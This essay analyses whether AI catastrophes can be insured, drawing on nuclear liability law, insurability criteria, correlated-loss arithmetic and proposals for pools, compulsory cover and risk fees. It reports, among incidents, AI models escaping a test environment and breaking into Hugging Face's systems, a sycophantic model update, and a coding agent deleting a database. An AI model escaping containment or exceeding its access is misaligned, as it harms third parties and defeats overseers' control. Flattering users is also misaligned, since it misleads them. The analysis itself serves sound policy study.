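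This theory fits the nuclear industry well, but the industry is not a very good test of it. Liability insurers cover only a small share of a catastrophe, and their prices barely affect what an operator spends on safety. INPO has the best record of changing how companies behave, but it is not an insurer. Insurance helped by making it harder for an operator to leave INPO, though the operators had founded it for other reasons. Oil and gas drilling provides better evidence that compulsory cover can work. Trout cites research by Judson Boomhower showing that requiring cover reduced environmental damage from drilling.

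Trout's 2024 paper itself says that insurance cannot fully replace regulation. It attributes the success of nuclear self-regulation to peer pressure, the industry's dependence on fragile public trust and the constant threat of government action. Similarly, the presidential commission on the 2010 Deepwater Horizon oil spill recommended that oil companies create their own version of INPO. Morse's *BP Deepwater Horizon*, which summarizes the commission's report for the British rail industry, stresses that this body was meant to supplement government regulation.

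Other industries may find INPO hard to copy. Taylor and Wolak compare nuclear operators with the banks that took excessive risks before the 2008 financial crisis. The banks were also under federal supervision, and one bank's failure could damage the others. But bankers had little reason to fear that a disaster at one firm would close them all, because governments regard finance as essential. Reactor operators did fear this, because utilities can generate electricity in other ways.

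## Are AI risks uninsurable in the way reactor accidents were?

Most everyday AI losses look insurable, at least once insurers have more claims to learn from. An AI catastrophe is uninsurable because it could cost more than insurers can pay, which was also the main reason a reactor accident was uninsurable in 1957. Some people also fear AI disasters so large that nobody would be left to pay for them.

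### Three kinds of loss

In 2022 Air Canada's chatbot told a customer about a discount that did not exist, and the airline had to pay C$812. Other ordinary losses occur when a coding agent deletes a company's database or an AI legal assistant invents a precedent. These losses usually happen to different businesses at different times, so insurers can average them out.

Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026), in *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, estimated that recorded AI incidents roughly doubled each year from 2023 to 2025. Use grew so much faster that incidents per use fell by about 80 percent, though they warn that the data are noisy. The worst incidents became more serious over the same period, and families are now suing developers over deaths. A risk that produces fewer but larger claims is harder to insure.

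The same report predicts that private insurers will offer limited cover for AI catastrophes costing less than $50 billion and almost none above that. The threshold is approximate, but insurers did pay about $32.5 billion after the attacks of September 11, 2001. A government can pay far more than insurers can. The hypothetical $7 billion accident in WASH-740 and the Fukushima disaster were both catastrophic but payable, because the country could afford the damage even though the operator could not.

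Even a government might be unable to pay for the very worst losses. Trout and colleagues put the cost of COVID-19 to the United States at about $20 trillion, or two-thirds of the country's current annual output. An AI-assisted biological attack could be worse. If AI killed everyone, as some experts fear it could, nobody would be left to pay or receive compensation.

### AI and the 1957 reactor on the same test

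In 1982 Baruch Berliner, an actuary at the reinsurer Swiss Re, published nine criteria for judging whether private insurers can cover a risk. In October 2025 the Geneva Association, the insurance industry's think tank, applied them to generative AI (models that produce text, images or code). The criteria didn't exist in 1957, so the last column below assesses reactors using what insurers and Congress knew at the time.

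| Criterion | Generative AI in 2025 | A power reactor in 1957 |
|---|---|---|
| Losses happen at random | Hard to judge without systematic testing | Met, since accidents were unintended |
| The largest loss is manageable | Fails: one failure could disrupt many businesses | Fails: $7 billion or more, against $60 million of insurance |
| The average loss is moderate | Fails: misinformation or fines could be very costly | Fails: for the worst accident alone, estimates ran from $500,000 to $7 billion |
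| Losses are frequent enough to estimate | Little data yet, but probably enough in the medium term | Fails: no record of losses, and perhaps one major accident in 100,000 reactor-years or fewer |
| Insurers know enough about the customer | Fails: they cannot easily check how a business uses AI | Mostly met: there were few sites, and insurers inspected them |
| Premiums are adequate and affordable | Uncertainty raises prices, especially for small businesses | Met for the first $60 million only |
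| Coverage limits are acceptable | Insurers hesitate to offer high limits | Fails: operators refused to go ahead with $60 million |
| Cover fits public policy | Harmful or biased content may make some cover unacceptable | Met: Congress wanted reactors and a fund for victims |
| The law permits cover | Copyright, liability and AI laws are still changing | Met, though liability rules varied by state |

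The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, gives two versions of the Geneva Association's result in *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026). In the paper's summary, generative AI fails three criteria and is under strain on five. In its list of key judgments, six criteria are under strain, and the failed criteria include loss frequency instead of average loss.

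The first version is right. The Geneva Association's summary singles out the maximum loss, the average loss and information asymmetry (customers know much more about their risk than insurers do). Elsewhere, CSIS reports that AI risk met one criterion and that the other five are under strain. The one it met was probably loss frequency, so CSIS's key judgments may have listed AI's best result as a failure.

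The association calls its own grading subjective, and its grade for average losses is the least convincing. CSIS defends that grade by pointing out that AI losses have ranged from C$812 at Air Canada to $1.5 billion for Anthropic's copyright settlement. But a wide range is a problem only if insurers cannot tell which customers are likely to have the large losses. Fire losses range from a scorched kitchen to a destroyed refinery, and insurers handle this by charging homeowners and refinery operators different premiums.

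An insurer can count a factory's sprinklers, but at the moment it often cannot tell which AI model a customer uses, what the model can do without approval or whether anyone checks its work. This can lead to moral hazard, if insured businesses stop checking, and to adverse selection, if the businesses most at risk are the most likely to buy insurance. The Geneva Association's survey of 600 businesses found that those that had had severe AI failures wanted insurance more than others did. This may indicate adverse selection, though the failures could also have made those businesses more careful.

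The maximum loss from AI is very large, as it was for the early reactors. Insurers will have plenty of AI claims to learn from, whereas they had no reactor accidents to study. However, although they could inspect every reactor site, it is hard for them to see what their AI customers are doing.

In *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance*, Trout (2026) argues that data are easier to get for AI than they were for reactors, because testers can cheaply attack a live AI system to see how it fails. This argument works well for ordinary mistakes but less well for catastrophes, since a test can reveal a weakness without showing how much damage it would do across the economy. Test results also go out of date quickly. Trout and colleagues report that the length of task an AI agent can complete alone is doubling about every four months, so an agent could handle tasks eight times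 as long by the end of a one-year policy.

### How one model could cause thousands of claims

Suppose an insurer covers 10,000 businesses that use AI, and each has a 1 percent chance per year of making a $1 million claim. The insurer expects 100 claims a year, costing $100 million in total. If the claims are independent, the actual number will usually be between about 90 and 110, and the worst year in a thousand would bring about 130.

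Now suppose that all the businesses use the same model, and a tenth of each one's risk comes from a possible defect in it. The defect has a 1 in 1,000 chance of appearing in any year, and if it does, every business makes a claim. Each business still has a 1 percent chance of a claim, so the average cost is the same, but the worst year is much more expensive:

| Share of the risk that comes from the common defect | Average claims per year | Typical swing | Cost of the worst year in 1,000 |
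|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 10 claims | about $130 million |
| One-tenth | 100 | about 310 claims | $10 billion |
| All | 100 | about 1,000 claims | $10 billion |

With n policies, a yearly chance p of a claim on each and a correlation ρ between any two customers' claims, the typical swing as a share of the average is

√[(1 − p)(1 + (n − 1)ρ) / (np)].

If ρ is zero, the swing is almost the same as the 1/√(np) for independent car crashes, and it shrinks toward zero as the insurer sells more policies. If ρ is positive, the swing never falls below √[ρ(1 − p)/p], however many policies the insurer sells. In the middle row ρ is about 0.1, so 10,000 policies spread the risk no better than ten independent ones.

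If the insurer charged only the average cost of claims, it would need 100 years of premiums to pay for the bad year. The first large reactor pool faced a similar shortfall. An insurer could instead hold $10 billion in reserve, but investors would want to be paid for risking that money. If they wanted 5 percent a year more than the reserve earned, customers would pay an extra $500 million a year. Each business would then pay $60,000 for cover against an average loss of $10,000. Reinsurers could reduce the extra charge by using the same reserve to back hurricane and earthquake policies, since a hurricane, an earthquake and an AI disaster are unlikely to all happen in the same year.

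The example exaggerates by having every customer suffer at once, but businesses do depend on very few models. According to Trout and colleagues, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google supply more than 80 percent of the models that businesses use. In 2025 an update to OpenAI's GPT-4o made it flatter users and sometimes reinforce their delusions, and OpenAI reversed the change a week later. A similar mistake in a model that approves loans or reads medical scans could lead to many claims before anyone noticed.

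Trout and colleagues also give reasons to expect less correlation than this. Developers offer several models that tend to fail in different ways, many companies keep a second developer's model as a backup, and developers can often fix flaws quickly. But a backup is most useful when a model stops working. It may not help if the model keeps running and gives wrong answers that look right.

Insurers can also exclude losses that start with a fault in the underlying model, as Trout and colleagues recommend for now. This exclusion makes the remaining risks easier to insure but leaves customers to pay for the shared failure themselves. It could also cause disputes, because without detailed records it may be impossible to tell whether a bad answer came from the model or from the customer's setup.

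### What insurers cover now

Many insurers are preparing to exclude AI from ordinary business policies. CSIS reports that more than 60 American property and casualty insurers filed for permission to do so in 2026. The news site The Information reported in April that state regulators had approved more than 80 percent of such requests. Most of the filings use standard wording that became available in January.

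Some insurers want much broader exclusions. The Financial Times reported in November 2025 that W.R. Berkley had proposed to exclude claims involving "any actual or alleged use" of AI. A business could then lose its cover because the person suing it mentioned AI, even if AI had nothing to do with the harm. In October 2026 John Doyle, chief executive of the insurance broker Marsh, warned that a broad exclusion could create "real confusion and uncertainty" (Saini, 2026, *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says*).

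These filings do not show how many businesses have lost cover. AIG, for example, obtained the option to exclude generative AI but said it had no current plans to use it. For now, most cover for AI is "silent", meaning the policy does not mention AI but may still pay for losses it causes. Trout and colleagues estimate that more than 90 percent of insurers' exposure to AI agents was silent as of March 2026. PYMNTS's *Insurance Industry May Be Unprepared for Agentic AI Risks* notes that some in the industry consider such warnings overblown and part of a campaign to sell new policies. Trout's employer, the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), sells such policies, so the estimate deserves some caution.

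Silent cover can be uncertain when an AI system causes the harm. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to Insurance Business' *OpenAI's rogue AI agents expose a gap in cyber coverage*, most cyber policies require an unauthorized human intruder or malicious software that a human has deployed. It is therefore unclear whether such policies would cover a break-in by an AI agent acting on its own.

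Specialist insurers cover AI explicitly, but only for modest sums. CSIS reports limits of up to $25 million per customer at Armilla and $50 million at AIUC. The reactor insurance pools of 1957 offered more than ten times the larger limit per site, adjusted for inflation, and they already existed when insurers excluded reactor accidents from ordinary policies. Insurers are adding AI exclusions while the specialist market is still small.

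The largest developers can buy more insurance than their customers, but not nearly enough for a catastrophe. On October 8, 2025, the Financial Times, citing people familiar with the policy, reported that OpenAI had up to $300 million of cover for emerging AI risks. Kevin Kalinich of Aon, which arranged the cover, said that insurers did not yet have enough capacity for the companies that supply models.

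Anthropic agreed in 2025 to pay $1.5 billion, five times OpenAI's reported insurance cover, to settle a copyright case. CSIS says the money came from Anthropic's own funds. The case is weak evidence about catastrophes because it concerned how the company had obtained and copied books, not an accident. It does show that a large developer can pay $1.5 billion without insurers, but that developer could still be unable to pay the damages from a $50 billion accident.

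Both companies have reportedly considered setting up a captive, a subsidiary that insures its parent. A captive can set money aside for claims and buy reinsurance, but it does not share one developer's losses with the others. Trout also argues that a captive is not independent enough to act as a real check on its parent.

Developers also use contracts to limit what they owe. OpenAI's standard business terms limit its total liability to what the customer paid in the previous 12 months, and other developers offer similar terms, with exceptions for some intellectual property claims. A business that paid $100,000 for a model and lost $10 million because of it might recover only $100,000. The Price-Anderson Act channels liability to the operator, whereas these contracts shift it from the developer to customers who may be less able to pay. But a contract binds only the people who sign it, so other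 people who are injured could still sue the developer for their full losses.

### Will AI insurance mature as cyber insurance did?

Exclusions and low limits may just be signs of a young market. The first cyber policies appeared in the late 1990s with narrow terms and very low limits, while insurers gradually removed computer losses from ordinary policies. After large data breaches in the 2010s gave insurers a record of claims, cyber insurance became a standard product. The law firm Fenwick thinks AI insurance is following a similar path, but faster and with more variation between insurers.

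Kenneth Abraham, who doubted that insurers do much to reduce harm, is more optimistic that they will learn to cover AI. In May 2026 he and Catherine Sharkey, another insurance law scholar, argued that worries about whether AI can be insured would prove "either exaggerated or unwarranted". They pointed out that insurers were already paying some AI claims under existing policies. Trout and colleagues think businesses could buy billions of dollars of explicit AI cover by 2030 if insurers share data and agree on standards.

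Cyber insurance is a good precedent for ordinary AI losses, but that market took about 20 years to mature. Trout and colleagues cite estimates that it still covers only 1 to 10 percent of cyber losses across the economy, and that even insured businesses recover 28 percent of the cost of an average breach. If AI insurance covered a similar share, most losses would still fall on businesses and the people they harm.

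CSIS also argues that AI is harder to insure than cyber risk because a defect in a model could affect thousands of its users, whereas a breach at one company does not automatically spread to others. The difference is smaller than CSIS suggests. In 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike disabled computers around the world, and Trout puts the cost in the tens of billions of dollars. The cyber insurance market grew even though insurers already had to deal with correlated losses.

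Optimists and pessimists about insuring AI risk are often discussing different losses. Abraham and Sharkey's evidence concerns claims that existing policies can pay. Trout and colleagues are also hopeful about that market, but they expect almost no private cover for catastrophes above $50 billion. Both views could be right, and the disagreement is over how large a loss from a shared failure private insurers could learn to cover.

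If AI insurance is maturing as cyber insurance did, insurers should raise limits well above $50 million without government help, including for losses caused by the underlying model. Higher limits only on policies that exclude those losses would be little evidence of this, because those losses are the risk in dispute.

The timing of claims would be even better evidence. If claims depend mainly on a customer's industry and precautions, insurers can sort customers by risk and rely on averages. But if claims from unrelated businesses cluster after a change to an AI model they all use, selling more policies will not protect the insurer. Insurers could look for this pattern now if they recorded the model and version involved in each claim. The Lloyd's Market Association, which represents insurers in the London market, found in 2025 that those insurers collected little information about customers'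 use of AI.

A large shared loss would also show whether insurers would stay in the market. They kept insuring reactors after Three Mile Island, but those claims were well within their limits. After September 11, they quickly limited or withdrew terrorism cover, and some construction projects and flights stopped until governments stepped in. An AI catastrophe would cost insurers far more than Three Mile Island did, so September 11 is probably the better guide.

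## What would capped and pooled liability for AI developers look like?

If private insurers will not cover an AI catastrophe, Congress could require the leading developers to insure against one and to share one another's losses. Five developers could match the total promised by all American reactor operators if each promised about $3.2 billion. But a catastrophe might bankrupt one of them or leave several unable to pay at once. Researchers have proposed several such schemes, while lawmakers have shown more interest in auditing developers than in making them buy insurance.

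### Trout's 2024 proposal

In 2024 Trout, then an independent researcher, proposed limited, strict and exclusive liability for the developers of the most advanced models. It would apply to "Critical AI Occurrences", his term for events that caused catastrophic losses or easily could have. A law might define them by the size of the loss, the way the system failed, the kind of threat (such as a biological weapon) or the target (such as a power grid). Developers would have to insure against this liability.

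The nuclear rules do not treat near misses this way. After Three Mile Island, the operator kept its usual legal defenses because the NRC found that the accident was not an extraordinary nuclear occurrence. Under Trout's definition, a comparable AI accident could qualify, and anyone it hurt would not have to prove negligence. But deciding what could easily have happened leaves more room for argument than adding up the damage.

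Trout would make liability strict because he thinks developers can usually prevent harm most cheaply. A business that uses a model can check the model's work, but it can do less to prevent harm as the model acts more on its own and the developer comes to know far more about the model than the business does. Under strict liability, a developer could not defend itself by arguing that it had been careful, but it could still argue that the victim had wrongfully caused the harm or failed to limit the loss.

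In 2025 Trout added another reason for strict liability. Courts often judge carelessness by comparing a firm with the rest of its industry, so a single insurer covering every developer could reduce claims by keeping the industry's standards low. Low standards would not help the insurer under strict liability, because developers would be liable whether or not they were careless.

Exclusive liability, or legal channelling, as in Japan, means that victims could sue only the developer. One accident would lead to claims on one policy instead of on the policies of every hospital, bank and software company involved, so insurers could put more money behind that policy. The drawback is that those businesses would have less reason to be careful, as makers of reactor pumps do now. Contracts could restore some of that incentive. As Trout and colleagues point out, such laws usually restrict only whom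 victims can sue, and the liable firm can still try to recover money from others.

Trout argues for a cap on liability. Bankruptcy already limits what victims can collect, so a cap well above what a developer could pay takes little from them, and compulsory insurance can leave them better off. He thinks premiums would be prohibitive without a cap. He also expects higher liability to do little to increase spending on safety against very rare disasters, so a cap far above about $200 billion would lead developers to build or release less without making them more careful.

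Suppose a developer has a 1-in-10,000 chance each year of causing $1 trillion of damage, and has to insure everything it could owe. Its expected liability is $20 million a year with a $200 billion cap and $100 million without one. If the developer has already taken every precaution that works, the extra $80 million is just a tax on its business. But suppose one more precaution, costing $30 million a year, would halve the risk. It would reduce the developer's expected liability by $10 million a year with the cap and $50 million without it, so the developer would pay for it only if its liability were uncapped.

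Trout's argument therefore depends on developers running out of useful precautions before their liability reaches $200 billion, a figure he offers as an example and does not derive. He also weakened the argument in 2025 by writing that competition plausibly pushes developers to do too much as well as to take too little care. If so, a higher cap that slowed them down would do some good.

The figure also fits badly with his point about bankruptcy. Google's parent company had a market value of about $2 trillion in 2024, so a $200 billion cap would be far below what it could pay and would protect its shareholders at victims' expense. For a start-up worth $20 billion, the same cap would hardly matter unless someone else had promised the money.

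Trout has a stronger case for compulsory insurance. Developers are partly judgment-proof, so liability alone will not make them careful enough. The developer that moves fastest may also be the one that most underestimates the danger, a version of the winner's curse, in which the highest bidder at an auction tends to be the one who overestimated the prize. A premium would charge even an overconfident developer a definite amount every year. If every developer has to buy cover, the careful ones cannot drop out and leave insurers with the riskiest. Trout also expects insurers to inspect developers and study how accidents could happen, as they do for reactors. However, reactor premiums have had little effect on what operators spend on safety.

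### A mutual instead of captives

The 2024 paper did not say how much insurance developers should buy. In 2025 Trout suggested requiring only a few frontier developers to buy at least about $2 billion of cover each, for a short list of catastrophes. Insurers could not exclude biological weapons, critical infrastructure failures or the combined effects of many AI agents. He contrasts this with a law requiring many businesses to carry perhaps $100 million of general cover, which he thinks would mostly pay for routine claims and change little.

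He does not expect ordinary insurers to sell such a policy willingly. He estimates from conversations with them that a few hundred million dollars of cover would cost 6 to 10 percent of the limit each year, or $18 million to $30 million for a $300 million policy. He thinks nobody would offer cover much above $500 million. If those premiums only matched average claims, a 10 percent rate would mean insurers expected to pay the full limit once every ten years. Much of the price probably reflects the insurers' own uncertainty instead.

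Trout proposes that developers form a mutual insurer, as reactor operators did with NEIL. The mutual would return any surplus to its members and could borrow engineers from them. If developers refused, the government could make insurance companies form a joint association to sell the cover, probably at a higher price. Either body would probably have a monopoly.

A developer could not meet the requirement through its own captive insurer, which would have little reason to pay for safety research that also helped rivals. Trout would accept only insurers with a high rating for financial strength.

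A mutual would give competitors control over one another's access to the market. In January 2026, Trout noted that federal law exempts insurers from many antitrust rules but still forbids boycotts, so a mutual could not arbitrarily turn a developer away. This offers some protection, but established developers could still set conditions that would be expensive for newcomers.

The cap is less important in this version because the requirement to buy insurance does not depend on it. Trout says a cap would lower premiums but add some moral hazard.

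Trout now works at AIUC, an AI insurance company, but he finished the research before he joined, and AIUC did not fund it. Mandatory insurance would probably bring the insurance industry more business. But the mutual he prefers, a nonprofit owned by developers, would take the largest policies away from commercial insurers, so his preference is not an obvious case of self-interest.

### Who would pay under the other proposals

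| Scheme | Who pays | Up to what sum | For which events |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price-Anderson Act, large reactors | The site's insurers, then all operators | About $16.3 billion | Nuclear accidents |
| Trout, 2024 | The developer and its insurer | A cap, perhaps about $200 billion | Critical AI Occurrences, including near misses |
| Trout, 2025 | The developer and a mutual or joint insurer | Insurance of at least about $2 billion, with an optional cap | A short list of catastrophes |
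| CSIS, 2026 | Private insurance, then an industry pool, then the government | About $500 million, then tens of billions, then federal money with no stated limit | Failures of widely used models that cause losses above a set total |

CSIS wants Congress to prepare a federal backstop but wait to start it until there is better data on AI incidents. The government would pay only after the industry had paid its share, so that developers and insurers would still lose money in a disaster. CSIS attributes the private sums in the table to Trout and colleagues, who describe the proportions in their diagram as illustrative. Neither group calculated the sums from the likely cost of an AI catastrophe.

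CSIS also wants the law to define in advance which model failures count, how large the total loss must be, and which official decides. This is sensible, as Merck's dispute over the 2017 NotPetya cyberattack shows. The drug company spent years fighting its insurers over roughly $1.4 billion because they said the attack was an act of war. They settled in January 2024, the day before New Jersey's highest court was due to hear the case.

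CSIS is less convincing when it says that a backstop would cost nothing if no catastrophe happened. Heyes's point about free car insurance applies here too, since developers would benefit from the backstop every year. The government could require security measures or a yearly premium in return. In a separate paper, Trout (2024) suggests charging developers an indemnity fee for each training run.

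The federal government has promised no money for large reactors under the Price-Anderson Act since 1982. CSIS describes the government as standing behind both of the Act's private layers, but that was true only of the early design. A guaranteed federal layer for AI would therefore be more generous than what reactor operators have now.

Henson (2025), in *Government-Backed Insurance for Artificial Intelligence Technologies*, also takes the Act as a model but applies it to a wider range of harm. Her examples include self-driving cars and software that assesses patients' risks. She argues that such harms are too unpredictable for ordinary insurance pricing and proposes a pricing model and government oversight. The case for public money seems weaker for these harms than for catastrophes, because car crashes and medical errors happen often enough for insurers to learn from them, and most would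 cost far less than an insurer could pay.

In *Catastrophic Liability*, Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025) propose using a liability cap to reward developers that document the risks they find, the trade-offs they make and the people responsible. They suggest that a federal body certify this work. They argue that the Price-Anderson Act shows how a cap can persuade companies to adopt strict safety standards voluntarily. The history does not really support this, because reactor operators needed a federal license whether or not they wanted the cap. A voluntary certificate might attract mainly the developers that already expected to pass.

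Documentation would also serve a different purpose under their approach than under Trout's. Kierans and colleagues point out that courts already consider voluntary standards when deciding whether a company was careless. In 1932 a court faulted a tugboat for lacking a working radio, even though many tugs went without one. Good records could therefore help a careful developer win a negligence case. Under strict liability, they would not protect the developer from liability, though they might lower its insurance premium.

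### A pool of five developers

None of these proposals specifies each developer's exact share of an industry pool, but the nuclear secondary layer provides a model for estimating it. If five developers had to raise $16 billion in equal shares after a catastrophe, each would owe $3.2 billion, about 19 times the $165.9 million maximum that a reactor's owner owes per reactor.

A large operator with twenty reactors, however, already promises about $3.3 billion, slightly more than each developer would, payable in installments of up to $494 million a year. On a similar schedule, a developer would pay about $500 million a year for more than six years, which a large company might manage. Victims would have to wait that long for full payment, and they would depend on all five developers staying in business until then.

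The table below shows what would happen if a member could not pay. In the last column, the other members have to make up the difference.

| Who cannot pay | Promised share | Money left in the pool | Extra cost to each of the others |
|---|---|---|---|
| One of five developers | $3.2 billion | $12.8 billion | $800 million |
| The owner of one reactor out of 95 | $165.9 million | $15.6 billion | $1.8 million per reactor |
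| The owner of 20 reactors out of 95 | $3.3 billion | $12.4 billion | $44 million per reactor |

The failure of one developer would damage the pool about as much as the failure of the twenty-reactor company. But the NRC can cover an operator's missing premium and recover the money from its plants, which could keep selling electricity. A regulator might recover less from an AI developer, particularly if the government had just ordered the developer to withdraw the model that earned most of its income.

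The developer that caused the catastrophe is also the most likely to fail, because it might face claims from customers and a collapse in sales as well as its bill from the pool. Trout and colleagues discuss making the rest of the industry responsible for what a bankrupt developer still owes. This would help victims, but it could push other developers toward bankruptcy. If one developer failed, the other four would owe $4 billion each. If a second failed, the remaining three would owe about $5.3 billion each.

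Several failures at once are plausible. Trout and colleagues warn that a catastrophic AI failure could set off a sell-off in technology shares and make credit harder to get. Developers that rely on investors' money would then have to pay their share just as investors became reluctant to provide more. Congress could reduce this risk by requiring developers to deposit part of their share in advance or get a bank to guarantee it, but either option would cost them money every year.

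Equal shares would be hardest on small developers. Nuclear operators pay for each reactor, so larger operators pay more. If AI developers paid according to how much people used their models, a developer with half the market would owe $8 billion of a $16 billion pool, and the pool would shrink by half if that developer failed.

One advantage of a small pool is that each developer would bear a fifth of any pooled loss, so it would have more reason to care about its own safety and its rivals'. The precaution that cuts the yearly chance of a catastrophe by 1 in 2,000 would save a developer an average of $1.6 million a year in pool payments, compared with about $83,000 for the owner of one reactor. The developer's saving is still only 8 percent of the precaution's $20 million cost.

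### What a developer would forfeit

A developer's liability works like a bond only if the developer loses its own money when its model causes harm. Suppose a developer worth $50 billion, with $2 billion of insurance, causes a $100 billion catastrophe. Under Trout's 2024 scheme with a $200 billion cap, it would lose everything, and victims would collect up to $52 billion. Under a close copy of the nuclear pool, with liability capped at $16 billion, the developer and each of its rivals would lose $3.2 billion, even though the rivals did not cause the accident.

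A copy of Price-Anderson would therefore work poorly as a bond. Congress could improve it by keeping the pool but leaving the responsible developer liable for the rest of the damage, as Germany did with reactor operators. If the other four developers contributed a combined $12.8 billion and the one at fault lost all $50 billion, victims could collect almost $63 billion, or nearly $65 billion with the insurance.

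A bond can also give buyers some evidence about a product. Suppose a careful developer has a 1-in-1,000 chance each year of forfeiting $2 billion, and a careless one has a 1-in-100 chance. Posting the bond costs the careful developer an average of $2 million a year and the careless one $20 million. If the bond attracted enough customers to raise profits by $10 million a year, only the careful developer would want to post it.

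Uniform compulsory insurance would remove this evidence. If the law made both developers buy the same $2 billion policy for $11 million a year, both could show customers the same certificate. If the insurer could turn developers away or set conditions, customers would still know that each insured developer had met a minimum standard, but not which one had done better. Trout suggests, for example, that insurers might require defenses against prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in the material that a model reads.

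Buyers could learn more from premiums based on risk. In the example, the careful developer would pay about $2 million and the careless one about $20 million. But the insurer would have to tell them apart, and buyers would have to see the prices. Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff, who have studied cyber insurance, doubt that insurers can price the differences between AI developers. Trout accepts that premiums may at first depend mostly on a developer's size, how widely people use its models, and in which industries. A large, careful developer could then pay more than a small, careless one, so premiums would be a poor guide to safety. They would still make growth more expensive, which might slow a reckless race.

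Voluntary insurance is not clear evidence of a developer's confidence in its product either. A developer that risks its own money shows some confidence, but extra insurance puts the insurer's money at risk, and a developer may buy it because it is worried. This problem, called adverse selection, is one reason to look at the price a developer pays for insurance instead of the amount of cover it has.

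Catastrophe bonds could let investors outside the insurance industry price the risk. AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* describes how a developer would pay investors a regular fee, and investors would put up money they could lose if a specified disaster happened. Regulators could require every frontier developer to issue some. Unlike with the bonds discussed above, the investors would lose their money in a disaster, while the developer would lose only the fees. Trout and colleagues doubt that the price would be very informative, because investors know far less than developers do. Catastrophe bonds provide only about 0.5 percent of cyber cover, partly because investors have to set aside the full amount in advance.

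Weil (2026), in *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, prefers compulsory liability insurance to audits by firms that developers choose. An insurer that misjudges a developer loses its own capital. According to CSIS, Weil fears a repeat of the years before the 2008 financial crisis, when companies shopped around for favorable credit ratings. CSIS replies that the state would license AI auditors and that some bills bar their staff from owning shares in the developers they check. Those rules would help, but an auditor would still have less to lose than an insurer with $2 billion at stake. CSIS has a reason to favor audits, because its paper was funded by Fathom, the nonprofit that developed this auditing model.

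### What lawmakers have proposed

California came closest to extending developers' liability for catastrophes. In 2024 its legislature passed a bill that, according to Trout, would have assigned liability for certain catastrophic harms more clearly to developers, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. The following year he signed a law that instead requires large developers to report their safeguards and protects whistleblowers.

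Several newer state measures would make developers harder to sue if they passed an audit. CSIS describes an Ohio bill, still in committee in early August 2026, that would have courts presume a verified developer was not liable for the kinds of harm the audit covered. A victim could overcome that presumption only with clear and convincing evidence that the developer had committed intentional misconduct, misled the auditor or hidden a serious risk. A California bill would also protect developers of certified systems from some liability. Connecticut enacted a milder version in June 2026. From July 2027, the state can license up to five auditors, whose findings will count as evidence in lawsuits.

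The Ohio bill would reverse an important part of the nuclear bargain. Reactor operators gave up legal defenses against claims from serious accidents, and victims got a fund to claim from. An AI developer would gain a defense by passing an audit, but the defense would provide no money for people harmed by the developer's model.

U.S. Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released a draft of the Great American AI Act in June 2026. It would require developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to hire a licensed auditor and undergo checks every six months. Each violation could bring a fine of up to $1 million a day, which would give developers a reason to comply but would not compensate victims. The draft would also block state laws on AI model development for three years.

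That block might apply to laws that Illinois and New York enacted in 2026, which require developers of the most advanced models to get outside audits. Illinois also requires these developers to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. CSIS points out that neither state licenses the auditors, sets standards for their independence or gives their findings legal effect. Developers might therefore pick their own reviewers and simply file the paperwork.

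None of these provisions combines a dollar cap on developers' liability with a duty to insure, but Congress has combined the two outside nuclear power. Under the SAFETY Act of 2002, which CSIS cites as a precedent for AI audits, a company selling an approved antiterrorism technology must carry the liability insurance that the Department of Homeland Security requires. If the technology fails in a terrorist attack, the company's liability cannot exceed the required coverage. Under the same rule, an AI developer required to carry $2 billion in coverage would owe at most $2 billion, regardless of its wealth or the harm it had done.

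## Who could answer for an AI catastrophe that no firm or insurer can pay for?

Nobody could pay for the worst AI catastrophes afterward, so a law meant to deter them has to make developers pay beforehand. Cristian Trout proposes that the government charge each developer a fee based on the estimated risk of its systems. Gabriel Weil, a law professor at Touro University, proposes that courts award very large punitive damages when a smaller accident reveals that a system could have caused a catastrophe. Both proposals require estimating the risk, and experts' estimates can differ by a factor of thousands.

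### Why the charge has to come first

Damages deter a developer only if it expects someone to collect them. In AXRP's *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil* (2024), a podcast interview, Weil said nobody could collect them if everyone were dead, the courts had stopped working, or the damages exceeded everything the developer and its insurers had. He believed insurance policies top out at around $10 billion.

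Weil gives an extreme example, in which a developer has a 50 percent chance of making $100 billion and a one-in-a-million chance of killing everyone. Its expected profit is $50 billion. If we value eight billion lives at $10 million each, roughly the figure American regulators use, the expected loss to the world is $80 billion. If the developer is worth $50 billion, its own expected loss is $50,000.

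Anyone paid to predict a catastrophe has a similar problem. *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (Lehmann, 2024) gives the example of a company that will pay a forecaster at the end of the quarter for estimating its chance of going bankrupt. The forecaster does best to say zero, because a bankrupt company will not pay. A reward for correctly predicting the end of the world is even less attractive, because the forecaster could not collect it.

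### Trout's indemnity program

Trout's program would work as follows:

1. Every developer whose systems could cause an uninsurable catastrophe has to enroll. The government promises to pay the damages the developer would owe.
2. Experts estimate the risk. The developers themselves take part in the survey, because they know things about their systems that outsiders do not.
3. The government sets each developer's fee according to its estimated risk.
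4. The government uses the fees to help pay for safety research.

If a system has a chance p of causing a loss D, the fee that reflects the full risk is p × D. For a 1-in-100,000 chance of a $10 trillion loss, that is $100 million. A precaution that halved the chance would lower the developer's fee by $50 million, so it would be worth taking if it cost $20 million. The government also charged reactor operators for its indemnity in 1957, but it based the fee on the reactor's capacity, so operators could not lower it by being more careful.

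Enrollment has to be compulsory because a developer worth $1 billion would not voluntarily pay $100 million to escape a debt it could never have paid.

The promise to compensate victims is the weakest part of the program. If the fees go to research, no fund builds up, and a $10 trillion loss is about a third of what the United States produces in a year. For the largest losses, the program would therefore act mainly as a tax that gives developers a reason to reduce the risk.

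Spending the money on research addresses a gap that Weil (2024), in *The limits of liability*, acknowledges in his own approach, since even fully liable developers would spend too little on research that also helps rivals. Trout would let developers choose which projects to support, and the government would add to their contributions by a method called quadratic financing. In its standard form, a project that receives contributions c₁, c₂ and so on ends up with

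(√c₁ + √c₂ + …)².

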